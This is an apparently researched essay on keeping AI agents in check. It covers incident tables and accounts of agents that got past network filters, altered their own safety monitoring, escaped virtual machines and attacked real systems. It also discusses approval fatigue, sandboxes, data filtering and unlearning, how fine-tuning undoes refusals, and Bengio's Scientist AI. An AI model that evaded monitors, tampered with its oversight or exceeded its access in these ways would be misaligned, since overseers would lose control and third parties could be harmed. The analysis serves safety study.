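| Medicare portal, June | Unclear | Unclear | Web access | Unauthorised access; no personal data |
| OpenAI training run, September | Filter on outgoing traffic | Agent overcame it | An outside chatbot | Unauthorised query |
| OpenAI coding agents, October | Safety monitoring | Agents changed it | Access to monitoring code | Weaker monitoring |

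### How quickly competence grew

AISI also tracks how well models can attack simulated networks when told to. In one 32-step simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 completed half of the steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version finished it in 6 of 10.

The difference between the two Mythos versions could easily be luck. Together they finished nine of the 20 attempts, and if they were equally good, a gap at least this wide would occur about 37% of the time. The progress from completing half the steps on average to repeatedly completing all of them is harder to explain by luck.

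Modest gains in skill can greatly raise an agent's chance of completing a long attack. In a simple model where the agent has the same chance q of succeeding at each of 32 steps, the steps are independent, and one failure ends the attempt, its chance of completing all 32 is q³².

| Success at each step (q) | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | about 3% |
| 96.3% | about 30% |
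| 98.4% | about 60% |

These aren't estimates of the models' actual reliability, because real agents can retry a step and some steps are much harder than others. But a defender who relies on many obstacles in a row should expect a similar pattern. A network can look almost secure against an agent that succeeds nine times in ten at each step, yet a slightly better agent can breach it more often than not. In the expected-loss calculation for the invoice agents, p would rise suddenly with no change to the boundary.

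The simulated network measures an agent's competence at a task evaluators have assigned, but not how often the agent will attack a real network unprompted or how well a particular sandbox will contain it.

### Two readings of the same record

On one reading, outside limits fail as systems become more competent. In both the Hugging Face attack and the September training run, an agent got past a control, which supports this reading. One investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence (2026), called it "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, cited the same attack as a significant loss of control and warned that similar events could occur in financial markets.

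The other reading is that most of the failures came from missing or badly set limits, and so show how much limits matter. Anthropic's three incidents and Meta's fit this reading best, as do the AISI runs, where the internet connection was open by choice, and the October cases, where agents could alter their own monitoring. A threat-hunting manager at the security company Forescout argues similarly in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* (2026) that instructions can't compensate for weak infrastructure. Forescout has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Anthropic's account of its own incidents supports it.

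Missing limits explain more of the recorded cases than defeated limits do. But any defeat can be redescribed as a missing limit, because after a breach engineers can always name a control that would have prevented it. A fairer test is whether they could have identified the gap beforehand. At OpenAI, they could have known that the package service had internet access and that nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning, but they couldn't have listed the undiscovered flaws that the agents exploited. The attack is therefore evidence of both missing and defeated limits. The undiscovered flaws are more worrying, because a checklist wouldn't have caught them.

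The two explanations also interact. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough. The lack of a limit did little harm until the models became competent enough to exploit it. An arrangement may therefore have been safe for two years only because older models weren't competent enough to exploit its weaknesses, and it may not be safe with newer ones.

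Competence didn't always make things worse, however. In Anthropic's incidents, Opus 4.7 carried on attacking after recognising that its target was real, while the newest of the three models stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into this, since the models faced different situations and nobody designed the runs as a comparison. Still, it is a reason not to assume that danger rises as much as competence does.

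The record is also a biased sample, because limits that hold rarely make the news. If a sandbox fails in one run out of 100,000, a company that carries out a million runs would have about ten breaches to disclose and about 999,990 uneventful runs that no newspaper would mention. The few failed attempts that became public were discovered through investigations of other incidents. For example, Transluce, an AI research organisation, found apparent agent attacks on a Canadian government archive, and the government reported no sign that they had succeeded.

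But some failures go unreported too. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published hadn't noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic found those from April only in late July. The public learned of the Medicare breach three months after it happened. Nobody knows whether more successes or more failures go unreported, so we can't infer from the number of reported breaches how often outside limits fail.

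A better comparison would run the same highly competent models on equally hard tasks, with and without tight network controls. AISI nearly has the data for this. It says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and it has described no comparable incident in them. When it published its report, it was still auditing those evaluations for behaviour it might have missed.

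## Do people keep the limits in place?

Even a limit that no agent could get past protects nobody once its owner removes it. Owners have a reason to remove limits, because a limit that blocks harm usually blocks some useful work too, as CaMeL did in nearly every test. The best-known argument that owners will remove them is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay, since expanded, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. He was responding to proposals such as Karnofsky's tool AI. He thought people who used tools would lose to people who used agents, because agents get more done and also become more intelligent.

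### The cost of a person in the loop

The economic half of the argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. As engineers speed up one part of a process, the slowest remaining part takes up a larger share of the total time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a share-trading system, for example, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast.

Let m be the time a machine takes to do a piece of work and h the time a person takes to check it. Removing the check makes the process (h + m)/m times as fast. Suppose the check always takes one minute, while the machine gets ten times faster and then ten times faster again.

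| Machine's time | Total with the check | Speed-up from removing the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 54 seconds | 1 minute 54 seconds | 2.1 times |
| 5.4 seconds | 65.4 seconds | 12.1 times |

The person is no slower in the last row than in the first, but removing them brings a far larger gain. Gwern adds that this gain may justify using an AI that is worse than the person in other respects.

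People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a person plays with the help of a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, from about 2007 more and more games were decided by the person's mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. People who only check a machine's work may also lose the skill they need to check it.

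Gwern thinks customers have always wanted results rather than advice. A driver, for example, wants to be at the destination, and directions are a substitute for that. He grants that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the move to agents, but he expects the pressure for it to remain.

### Why agents may also learn more

Gwern also argues from competence, offering what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. In the proof, T is the set of ways a tool could behave and A is the set of ways an agent could. An agent can choose only to report, as a tool does, so T ⊆ A, and the best behaviour in A is at least as good as the best in T.

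He says this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and enough time ahead of it to make up for what it loses by experimenting. The agent and the tool could also perform equally well. The proof compares the best behaviour in each set, but developers get whatever behaviour their training produces. "Best" also means best on the developers' own measure, so an agent could outscore a tool and be more dangerous.

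Gwern's stronger reason for expecting agents to pull ahead is that a system learns faster when it chooses what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find the temperature at which a chemical reaction starts to fail, on a scale from 0 to 1. It needs roughly 1/ε random tests to locate the temperature to within ε, but only about log₂(1/ε) if it chooses each test itself, because it can halve the remaining range every time. For ε = 0.001, that is about 10 tests instead of about 1,000. Few real problems divide so neatly, but the example shows why choosing the tests helps.

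He finds similar choices throughout machine learning. A network can choose which parts of its input to focus on and how long to compute, and other algorithms can choose its training examples or design. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It then played against itself, exploring positions that were not in those records, and improved from professional to superhuman strength. A robot arm also needs to experiment, because a collection of random arm movements would probably include no successful grips to learn from.

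However, most of these choices have no effect outside the computer. A network that concentrates on one corner of a picture changes only its own calculation, and AlphaGo played against itself on a simulated board. Gwern may be right that there is no hard boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only many layers that the algorithm could model and control, but a developer can still let a system act freely in the inner layers and block its access to the outer ones. The learning claim is a good reason to expect competent systems to come from training in which they act, but only the economic claim gives a company much reason to connect them to its bank account.

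Later practice partly supports the learning claim. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* describes how OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. The developers gave the model a set of tools without telling it when to use each, let it experiment on virtual machines, and rewarded it based on the results. But the model had to be able to do the tasks at a basic level before this training could begin, and it had learned to do so by predicting text. The later training used a tiny amount of data by comparison. This is close to Gwern's own view that reinforcement learning (learning from rewards for one's actions) is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

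Tools can also help a model after training. *OpenAI releases o3, a model that tops 99% of human competitors* (Buntz, 2025) quotes OpenAI's Mark Chen as saying that pairing reasoning models with tools "makes them smarter". His colleague Greg Brockman described one problem on which o3 had made 600 tool calls in a row. Both men were launching a product, but few developers would now dispute that tools help.

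### Access and authority

Drexler and Gwern are closer in their views than Gwern's reading list makes them sound. Gwern describes Drexler there as expecting narrow tools to win economically despite the benefits of agency, but Drexler also argued, in section 33 of *Reframing Superintelligence*, that competitive AI capabilities will not be boxed. He expected advanced AI to emerge from research and development spread across many organisations, so no single box could hold most of it. A developer might confine one troublesome system, but comparable systems would be at work outside, including those he expected defenders to use.

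In section 27, he argued that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. Direct machine control can have an advantage in tasks that depend on speed, such as guiding missiles or trading shares. When the stakes are high and the decision can wait, people can take advice from several AI systems and choose for themselves.

Both writers' claims fit into one comparison. Let t be the time a check takes, v the cost of each unit of delay, q the probability that the check stops a serious mistake, and L the loss from that mistake. The check is worth keeping as long as

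q × L > v × t.

Suppose checking a share trade takes 10 seconds, each second of delay costs £100, and one check in 1,000 prevents a £50,000 loss. The check costs £1,000 and saves £50 on average, so the firm will drop it. Now suppose a board spends a month and £1 million reviewing a merger, with a 5% chance of stopping a £500 million mistake. That review saves £25 million on average, and a faster computer wouldn't make it less worthwhile.

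Amdahl's law, which concerns only time, explains why people stop making frequent, quick decisions. Drexler's argument explains why they may keep making rare, important ones. His two sections are also consistent, because one is about access and the other is about authority. A company can let an AI system use nearly all its computers and still decide for itself which products to make.

This division is less clear in practice. Many quick decisions can add up to a strategic one that nobody consciously made. For example, a company might accept a thousand small changes to its software, then find that it can no longer operate without the agent that wrote them. A board choosing between options also depends on how an AI system has summarised them, which was Armstrong's worry about tools. Drexler claims that competition doesn't force leaders to give up strategic decisions, but they might still do so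 for convenience.

### What developers have allowed since 2022

The main products of the following years widened access much as Gwern predicted. Several of them began as limited previews.

| Date | Product | What the model could use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Text replies |
| March 2023 | ChatGPT plugins (OpenAI) | Web browsing, code, other companies' services |
| October 2024 | Computer use (Anthropic) | A screen, mouse and keyboard |
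| February 2025 | Claude Code (Anthropic) | A programmer's files and command line |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | Every tool in ChatGPT, in combination |

When OpenAI (2025) announced the last of these, it said the models could decide when and how to use the tools, and called the models a step towards a ChatGPT that carries out tasks independently. By May 2026, Anthropic was routinely giving Claude enough access to take down one of Anthropic's internal services, an idea the company would have rejected outright a year earlier.

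The table is weaker evidence for Gwern's argument than it appears. OpenAI may have launched ChatGPT without tools because it hadn't built them yet, so adding them later wasn't necessarily abandoning a safeguard. Some limits were also loosened because models had become better at programming, not because developers were less committed to keeping them. The access Anthropic gives its models internally is better evidence, because the company would once have refused it.

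Anthropic's explanation closely resembles the economic claim. As agents become able to do the work of a person or a team, people lose more by not using them, until that loss outweighs the risk, provided that the developer can make the product safe. The company also thinks failures have become less likely but potentially more damaging. Apollo Research likewise forecasts that limits on access will weaken. This is consistent with Drexler's claim about strategic decisions, because an agent may be able to crash a service without having any say in the company's plans.

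### Questions people stop reading

Claude Code shows how a limit can weaken without anyone deciding to remove it. In the first version, the model could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote to a file, ran a command or used the network. Within weeks, Anthropic saw signs of *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to each request as they receive more. Users approved about 93% of the requests.

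That percentage doesn't prove that users are careless. If only one request in 100 were harmful, a perfectly careful user would approve 99%. The overall rate doesn't show how often people approve the harmful requests, which is what matters. But if people pay less attention as requests multiply, then q, the chance that a check stops a mistake, falls too. Each check still takes time, so checking becomes less worthwhile as the agent makes more requests.

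Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching for trouble. Anthropic doubts that this will work as well with several agents at once, or when the commands are too complicated for people to notice that an agent has gone off course.

The company responded partly by automating the approvals. Claude Code's auto mode approves safer actions itself and stops roughly 83% of "overeager" ones, in which the agent does more than the user wanted. Automatic approval isn't subject to fatigue, as human reviewers are, but an agent that keeps trying will probably get past it. If an agent attempted ten overeager actions and the misses were independent, at least one would get through about 84% of the time.

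Anthropic also added the sandbox that blocks the network by default. Most actions inside it, such as writing to the project folder, no longer need the user's approval, and permission prompts fell by 84%. A user who once saw 100 prompts would now see 16, and would probably read them more carefully. But nobody checks what the agent does inside the sandbox, where it can still ruin the project.

A fixed boundary like this is more likely to last than a requirement to approve each action. Every approval request is another chance to waive the limit, usually in the middle of a task, when saying yes is the quickest way to continue. Someone sets a boundary once, before the work starts, and can allow only an administrator to change it. The agent then works inside it without interruptions, so the boundary adds very little delay. That removes much of the commercial pressure Gwern described, except on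 tasks that need something outside the boundary.

The boundary lasts longest if nothing near the agent can grant exceptions. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox determines whether each command runs inside it. A persuasive hidden instruction or a tired user's click can cause that process to run a command without the sandbox. The first version of Cowork put the whole agent inside a virtual machine, and no component outside the machine had the authority to let a command through.

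That version didn't last either, because of technical problems rather than user fatigue. Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main program outside and left only code execution inside. It also moved out the local tool servers, small programs that connect Claude to other software. They had been hard to audit inside the virtual machine and tended to break when it was updated, and some had to communicate with programs on the user's computer.

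Anthropic says moving the main program had minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and connections the code can use. Administrators now have to decide which tool servers to trust. So tired users are less likely to weaken a fixed boundary, but its designers can still move it, which changes it for every customer at once.

### When OpenAI took tools away

Developers sometimes keep limits in place. In April 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, but expected to release comparable models more broadly once defenders had strengthened critical systems.

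OpenAI went further by withdrawing access it had already granted. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later restored a narrower way to run code and reviewed each kind of work before allowing it to resume. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

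The broadest withdrawal followed the September incident in which an agent reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI abandoned the training of the model involved. In a statement quoted in Rediff's *OpenAI halts training of top AI models after agent bypasses curbs*, it said it was also pausing all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, "defined broadly". Before ending the pause, it would have to confirm that it had closed the gap and test the system further with simulated attacks.

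The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the suspension ended on 1 October, but OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11-day pause from the date of the incident. The wider suspension began after OpenAI had stopped the affected run, so it may have lasted less than 11 days.

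OpenAI had already cut most of the connections between its training systems and the internet, but had left some open for services that measured performance, kept logs and checked identities. While training was paused, it used teams of its own agents to test these limits. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found flaws in "almost every one of these services" that gave them limited internet access. The agents also escaped from virtual machines. However, in the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said they had found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI repaired the flaws before training resumed.

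OpenAI then gave the models back most of their tools, but not internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that they can again use browsers, code environments and tools for operating a computer, all offline. OpenAI replaced the live web with an "offline world" of stored pages where models can practise searching and using applications. This fits the distinction between the two halves of Gwern's argument. OpenAI evidently still thought its models needed to act in order to learn, but concluded that they could do so without acting on other people's computers.

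This is evidence against the view that competition always removes limits. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's stricter security caused significant costs and delays to research, and that the new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing used to run the models it covered. OpenAI accepted these costs and delays while its rivals kept developing their own models.

But OpenAI applies the limit where it loses the least revenue. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* distinguishes research settings from customers' use of its released models. An agent that books travel needs the live internet, and customers would notice at once if it worked only with stored pages. The withdrawals also followed breaches that had alarmed the company and the public, and Gwern allowed that this kind of fear might slow the adoption of agents. The withdrawals show that a developer can reverse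 course after a serious incident, but not that it would have imposed the same limits without one.

A stricter limit would be more of a burden. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, by the technology site Lowyat.NET, cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, on *air-gapping*, which means physically separating a data centre from the internet. Adler said research teams would have to work at data centres around the world, and he questioned whether the extra security would be worth it.

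OpenAI plans to keep models in training off the internet until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that the company hasn't described those safeguards. OpenAI can therefore restore access whenever it judges the risk acceptable. It will have more reason to do so if a rival gets a better model by training on the live web.

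## Can competence or goals be limited instead?

OpenAI cut off its models' access to the live internet during training, but it can restore that access. A safeguard inside the model wouldn't depend on how its owner sets up a network. If a model never learned how to culture a dangerous virus, it can't give the method from memory, whether it runs in a chat window or at a command line. Such safeguards matter most for *open-weight* models, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. The people who download such a model choose its tools and connections, so its developer can no longer restrict its actions and has to limit its competence or goals instead.

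### Safeguards that leave the skill in place

Refusal training and output filters, which block a model's answer before the user sees it, leave the model's competence intact. When AISI switched off the developers' cyber filters for its July tests, the skill at attacking networks was still there.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the filter out. They can also remove the refusals by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts. Each fine-tuning step adjusts the parameters slightly after the model processes one batch of text. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a few dozen steps have consistently been enough to undo the best refusal training.

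*Unlearning* methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model, but a few dozen fine-tuning steps usually restore it too. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. K-FADE, the method proposed in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), doesn't resist full fine-tuning either. However, a developer who saves the changes it made to the parameters can reapply them afterwards to make the knowledge unavailable again. This could help a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on the company's own computers, but it doesn't help once someone outside the company has the model file.

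### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Developers can also filter texts on a dangerous subject out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. Each model processed 550 billion tokens.

The filter used a list of terms taken from papers on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The strict version removed every document that contained two or more of them, about 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version, used in the final stage, ran the flagged documents through a trained classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

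To measure the result, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model can beat chance on such tests without knowing the biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, compared with 25% for guessing at random among the four choices. So the researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a stricter test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On the stricter test, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated knowledge.

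They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on the kind of text that had been removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models resisted throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

Still, 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of what the models processed in training, and an attack took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the texts to be harder to get than the computing power, because the public question set's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests. If someone shared a suitable collection, that obstacle would disappear.

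O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false biology in addition to filtering. This gave no convincing improvement, and fine-tuning on the false texts often raised the filtered models' test scores. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success by training models to predict the unwanted text badly. A model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts the next token. Let θ be the parameters, η the size of a step, and ∇L the direction in which the loss L rises fastest. In simplified form, the training alternated between two kinds of step:

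- ordinary step, on filtered text: θ → θ − η∇L
- suppression step, on unwanted text: θ → θ + cη∇L

The number c sets how strong the suppression is. Glarou and Jaggi took one suppression step after every 50 ordinary ones. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and removed the fifth of the training text that was most medical. Then they counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be fine-tuned on before it predicted such papers as well as a model of the same size trained on unfiltered text.

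| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million | 130,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

In the largest model, suppression multiplied the retraining needed by about 20, and its advantage grew with model size. But relearning still took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of what that model processed in training.

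The filtered models in this table also seem far less resistant to retraining than those in *Deep Ignorance*, which withstood 300 million tokens of it, but the two experiments measured different things. *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge of particular facts, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, which probably depends partly on vocabulary and style that it can pick up quickly. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered models were also small, so they were easy to match.

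### When the missing knowledge arrives as text

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 more questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They chose questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

They compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model so that harmful topics scramble its internal processing. The two methods had nearly opposite weaknesses.

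| What the attacker does | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tunes the model on the missing subject | Mostly holds | Fails much sooner |
| Fine-tunes it on unrelated text | Holds | Fails quickly |
| Puts the relevant passage in the prompt | Fails | Holds |
| Fine-tunes it and supplies the passage | Fails | Fails |

Models with both protections resisted a passage in the prompt, but nothing the researchers tested survived fine-tuning and a passage together.

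Filtering training data doesn't shrink what Sharkey and colleagues call a system's absolute capabilities, which include what it could do with tools it doesn't currently have. Filtering prevents a text-only system from giving a dangerous answer, but if the answer is online, the same system may still be able to give it with web search. The competence limit then holds only as long as someone withholds the search tool, which is a limit on actions. A developer who filters the training data because action limits are unreliable may still need an action limit to make the filter work.

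O'Brien and colleagues note that a search tool gives a malicious person limited extra help, because that person could have searched without the model. This is reassuring about misuse, at least when the information is easy to find and understand, but less so about an agent working alone, where no person was going to search. An agent with command-line and internet access could look up an attack technique halfway through a task and use it immediately.

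The dependence can also be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could leave dangerous knowledge out of a model and keep it in a separate database, which the model could consult only in trusted users' sessions. The company could then grant or withdraw access for each user without retraining the model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which proposes a longer-lasting unlearning method, also recommends pairing it with access controls where the risk is high.

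Tools can supply skill as well as facts, as with the calculator that GPT-4 could find online. Any measurement of a model's competence therefore depends on the tools it had during the test. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI found an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the company's "critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI said the model could find unknown flaws and develop attacks on secure systems without human guidance if it had the right tools and access. If a model seems harmless when tested without those tools, the tester has no reason to think it will still be harmless after a customer adds them.

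### Narrow models and limits on computing

A developer could build a model that knows only one subject, a modern version of Bostrom's stunting. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe two ways to do it: training on a limited dataset for one task, or distilling a specialist from a general model. They think even an agent, such as one that drives a car, might be safe to operate if it were narrow enough to make loss of control sufficiently unlikely. They would still restrict its actions to its own field, and warn that several narrow systems might collude.

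Foundation models have weakened Drexler's economic argument for building narrow systems. Distillation works better for translation than for research or programming, where a system needs broad knowledge and its users can't predict which parts of it a task will require.

Capping the computing used in training limits competence without anyone having to decide which subjects are dangerous. A common estimate of that computing is 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For the models in *Deep Ignorance*, it gives

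6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations.

Such a cap may help because, according to Bengio and colleagues, more computing makes loss of control both more likely and worse. They argue that it improves the skills an agent would need to escape, such as deception and hacking, and the skills that would let it do great damage afterwards.

But a cap on training computing lowers useful skills along with dangerous ones, and it weakens as methods improve. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of skill every year, a model that now takes eight times the permitted amount would fit under the cap in three years. The cap also doesn't cover the computing a model uses when it runs, which Bengio and colleagues list among the sources of recent progress. And it hardly affects someone who retrains an existing model, since the retraining in *Deep Ignorance* took a tiny fraction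 of the original computing.

### Useful skills and other developers

Filters have trouble separating harmful knowledge from related useful knowledge. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, suppression raised the loss on medical questions by 4.09 compared with an unfiltered model. It also raised the loss by 0.59 on biology questions, which the researchers wanted to protect, and by 0.16 on general questions. Filtering alone had already raised the biology loss by 0.44. Most of the damage was to medical knowledge, as intended, but someone who wanted the model for biology would notice the damage there too.

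Skill at attacking computers is probably harder to remove than knowledge of pathogens. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents. If 50 documents contain a particular fact, a filter that misses 1% of them leaves half a document on average. If 100,000 documents explain a programming technique, the same filter leaves 1,000, which may be plenty to learn from. Attacks on software also draw on ordinary knowledge of networks, operating systems and programming languages, and a filter strict enough to remove all of that would make the model bad at programming. Finding a flaw in order to repair it also takes much the same skill as finding it to break in.

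Developers therefore have a strong reason to keep a model's cyber skill and restrict who can use it. Refusals and filters on a hosted model do this imperfectly, and someone with a copy of the model's parameters can remove them.

A developer who accepts a weaker model can't make others do the same. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues used estimates from 2024 to put open-weight models six to twelve months behind closed ones. If a closed model gains a dangerous skill and open models follow after that interval, withholding the skill from one open model delays wide access only until a less cautious developer releases one that has it. The delay may still be useful, because defenders can use the time to repair systems.

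### An intelligent system without goals

Some researchers would work on an AI system's goals and leave its competence alone. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, has become their most prominent advocate. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he pointed out that agents in the year's incidents had coordinated "toward goals nobody had specified". The agents that attacked Hugging Face for days without improving their scores are an example.

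In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe agency as resting on three "pillars", each a matter of degree.

- *Affordances* are the scope a system has to act on the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can't move, has almost none, however intelligent they are.
- *Goal-directedness* is preferring one outcome to another. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that only estimates how likely each label is for a picture has no such preference, but it would acquire one if its builders gave one label twice the weight of another.
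- *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

Bengio and his colleagues claim that a system needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the means to act in the world) to threaten people's control over it, so removing any one would prevent most of that danger. Withholding tools reduces a system's affordances, and building a narrow model reduces its intelligence. Their own proposal, Scientist AI, keeps intelligence, tries to eliminate goal-directedness and sharply limits affordances as an additional precaution. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio launched to build it, still describes the aim in these terms.

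The design has two parts. A *world model* proposes theories that explain the data, and an *inference machine* uses them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. If D is the data, X a question, Y a possible answer and T a theory, the ideal output is

P(Y | X, D) = the sum over all theories T of P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D).

The system should weight each theory's prediction by the theory's probability, which depends on how well the theory fits the data and how simple it is. Suppose two equally simple theories fit the evidence about a new drug equally well. One implies that the drug will harm 40% of patients, and the other implies that it will harm none. The system should report a 20% risk. A system trained to find one good explanation might settle on the second theory and report no risk.

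Bengio and colleagues expect this to prevent manipulation because each question has only one correct output, determined by the data and the starting assumptions. A perfect Scientist AI would have no choice of replies, whereas Armstrong and O'Rorke worried about which approved reply their oracle would choose. A real system would only approximate the correct output, and a hidden goal could influence its answer within the margin of error. More computing should reduce that margin, so a cap on computing could make this kind of system less safe.

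### Training a predictor that has no stake in the outcome

Language models first learn to imitate human writing, and developers then reward them for answers that people like. Both stages may give a model goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes two changes to prevent this.

The first is *contextualisation*, which rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims about facts. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on combining safeguards, gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The data would record that the company made this statement on a certain date, leaving the system, called the Predictor, to estimate whether the product is safe. Similarly, the Predictor would treat a text in which someone wants to avoid death as evidence about that person, not as a drive to imitate.

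The second is *consequence invariance*, which means that training does not depend on what happens after people use a prediction. For example, a system that forecasts elections would get no reward for making its forecast come true by swaying voters.

If the wider system has to act, it does so through separate code that people can inspect. The code queries the Predictor for the probability of harm if the code gives an answer and if it withholds one, then compares the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the probability of harm is 2% with the answer and 1% without it. The log-odds are about −3.9 and −4.6, a difference of 0.7. If the largest permitted difference is 0.5, the code withholds the answer.

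The paper's main result is a proof that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. The intuition is that a Predictor could cause serious harm only by underestimating risks on many questions in a coordinated way, and training that ignores consequences does not encourage such coordination. If a disaster required 20 independent errors, each with a 10% chance, its probability would be 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰.

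They might still coincide for another reason, such as a gap in the data that affects all 20 answers. The chance of disaster could then be nearer 10% than 10⁻²⁰. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest mistakes caused by missing data, and they measure safety against what the available evidence implies, which may leave out a hazard. They also say what contextualisation must achieve but do not yet give a complete method for it. This is a large gap, because the system would have to sort a vast amount of text into claims and facts before the rest of the argument could apply.

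### Putting the goal back

The main objection to Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues raised themselves in 2025, is that its users can turn it into an agent. A user can ask the Predictor what an agent would do next to reach some goal, have other software carry out the answer, feed the result back and ask again. The Predictor supplies the intelligence, the software supplies the affordances and the user supplies the goal. This is Tallinn's master program, and it works as well with an honest predictor as with any other. The 2026 paper's guarantees cover goals that arise inside the Predictor and don't rule out using the Predictor in an agent.

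Bengio and colleagues propose having the Scientist AI check the questions and answers and block those that carry too much risk. The checker has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. But someone who controls the software can delete the check, so it protects people only where a responsible organisation runs the system. They accept that technical measures can't solve this alone and that laws and treaties are also needed.

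Removing goals could therefore prevent accidents in which a system pursues something nobody asked for. But it offers little protection against a person who asks for something terrible, or against a company that adds a goal because customers want tasks done. Gwern's economic argument also applies, since a system that only gives probabilities leaves the rest of the task to people.

Scientist AI may be more useful as a check on agents than as a replacement for them. *AI Safety* gives a hypothetical example in which an agent proposes to install a software patch and the Predictor forecasts the consequences, with other, partly independent controls in case the forecast is wrong. Used this way, Scientist AI limits actions by judging the likely effects of each one rather than by consulting a list. Such a check could in principle catch the script that overwrites a customer's record with blanks, which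 a filter on delete commands would miss.

For now, the proposal is mostly theory. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said researchers were still building the system. It reports that LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing for training and testing the main components at scale. Until such tests produce results, nobody can say how much less useful this kind of predictor would be than a language model.

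### A release that depended on propensity

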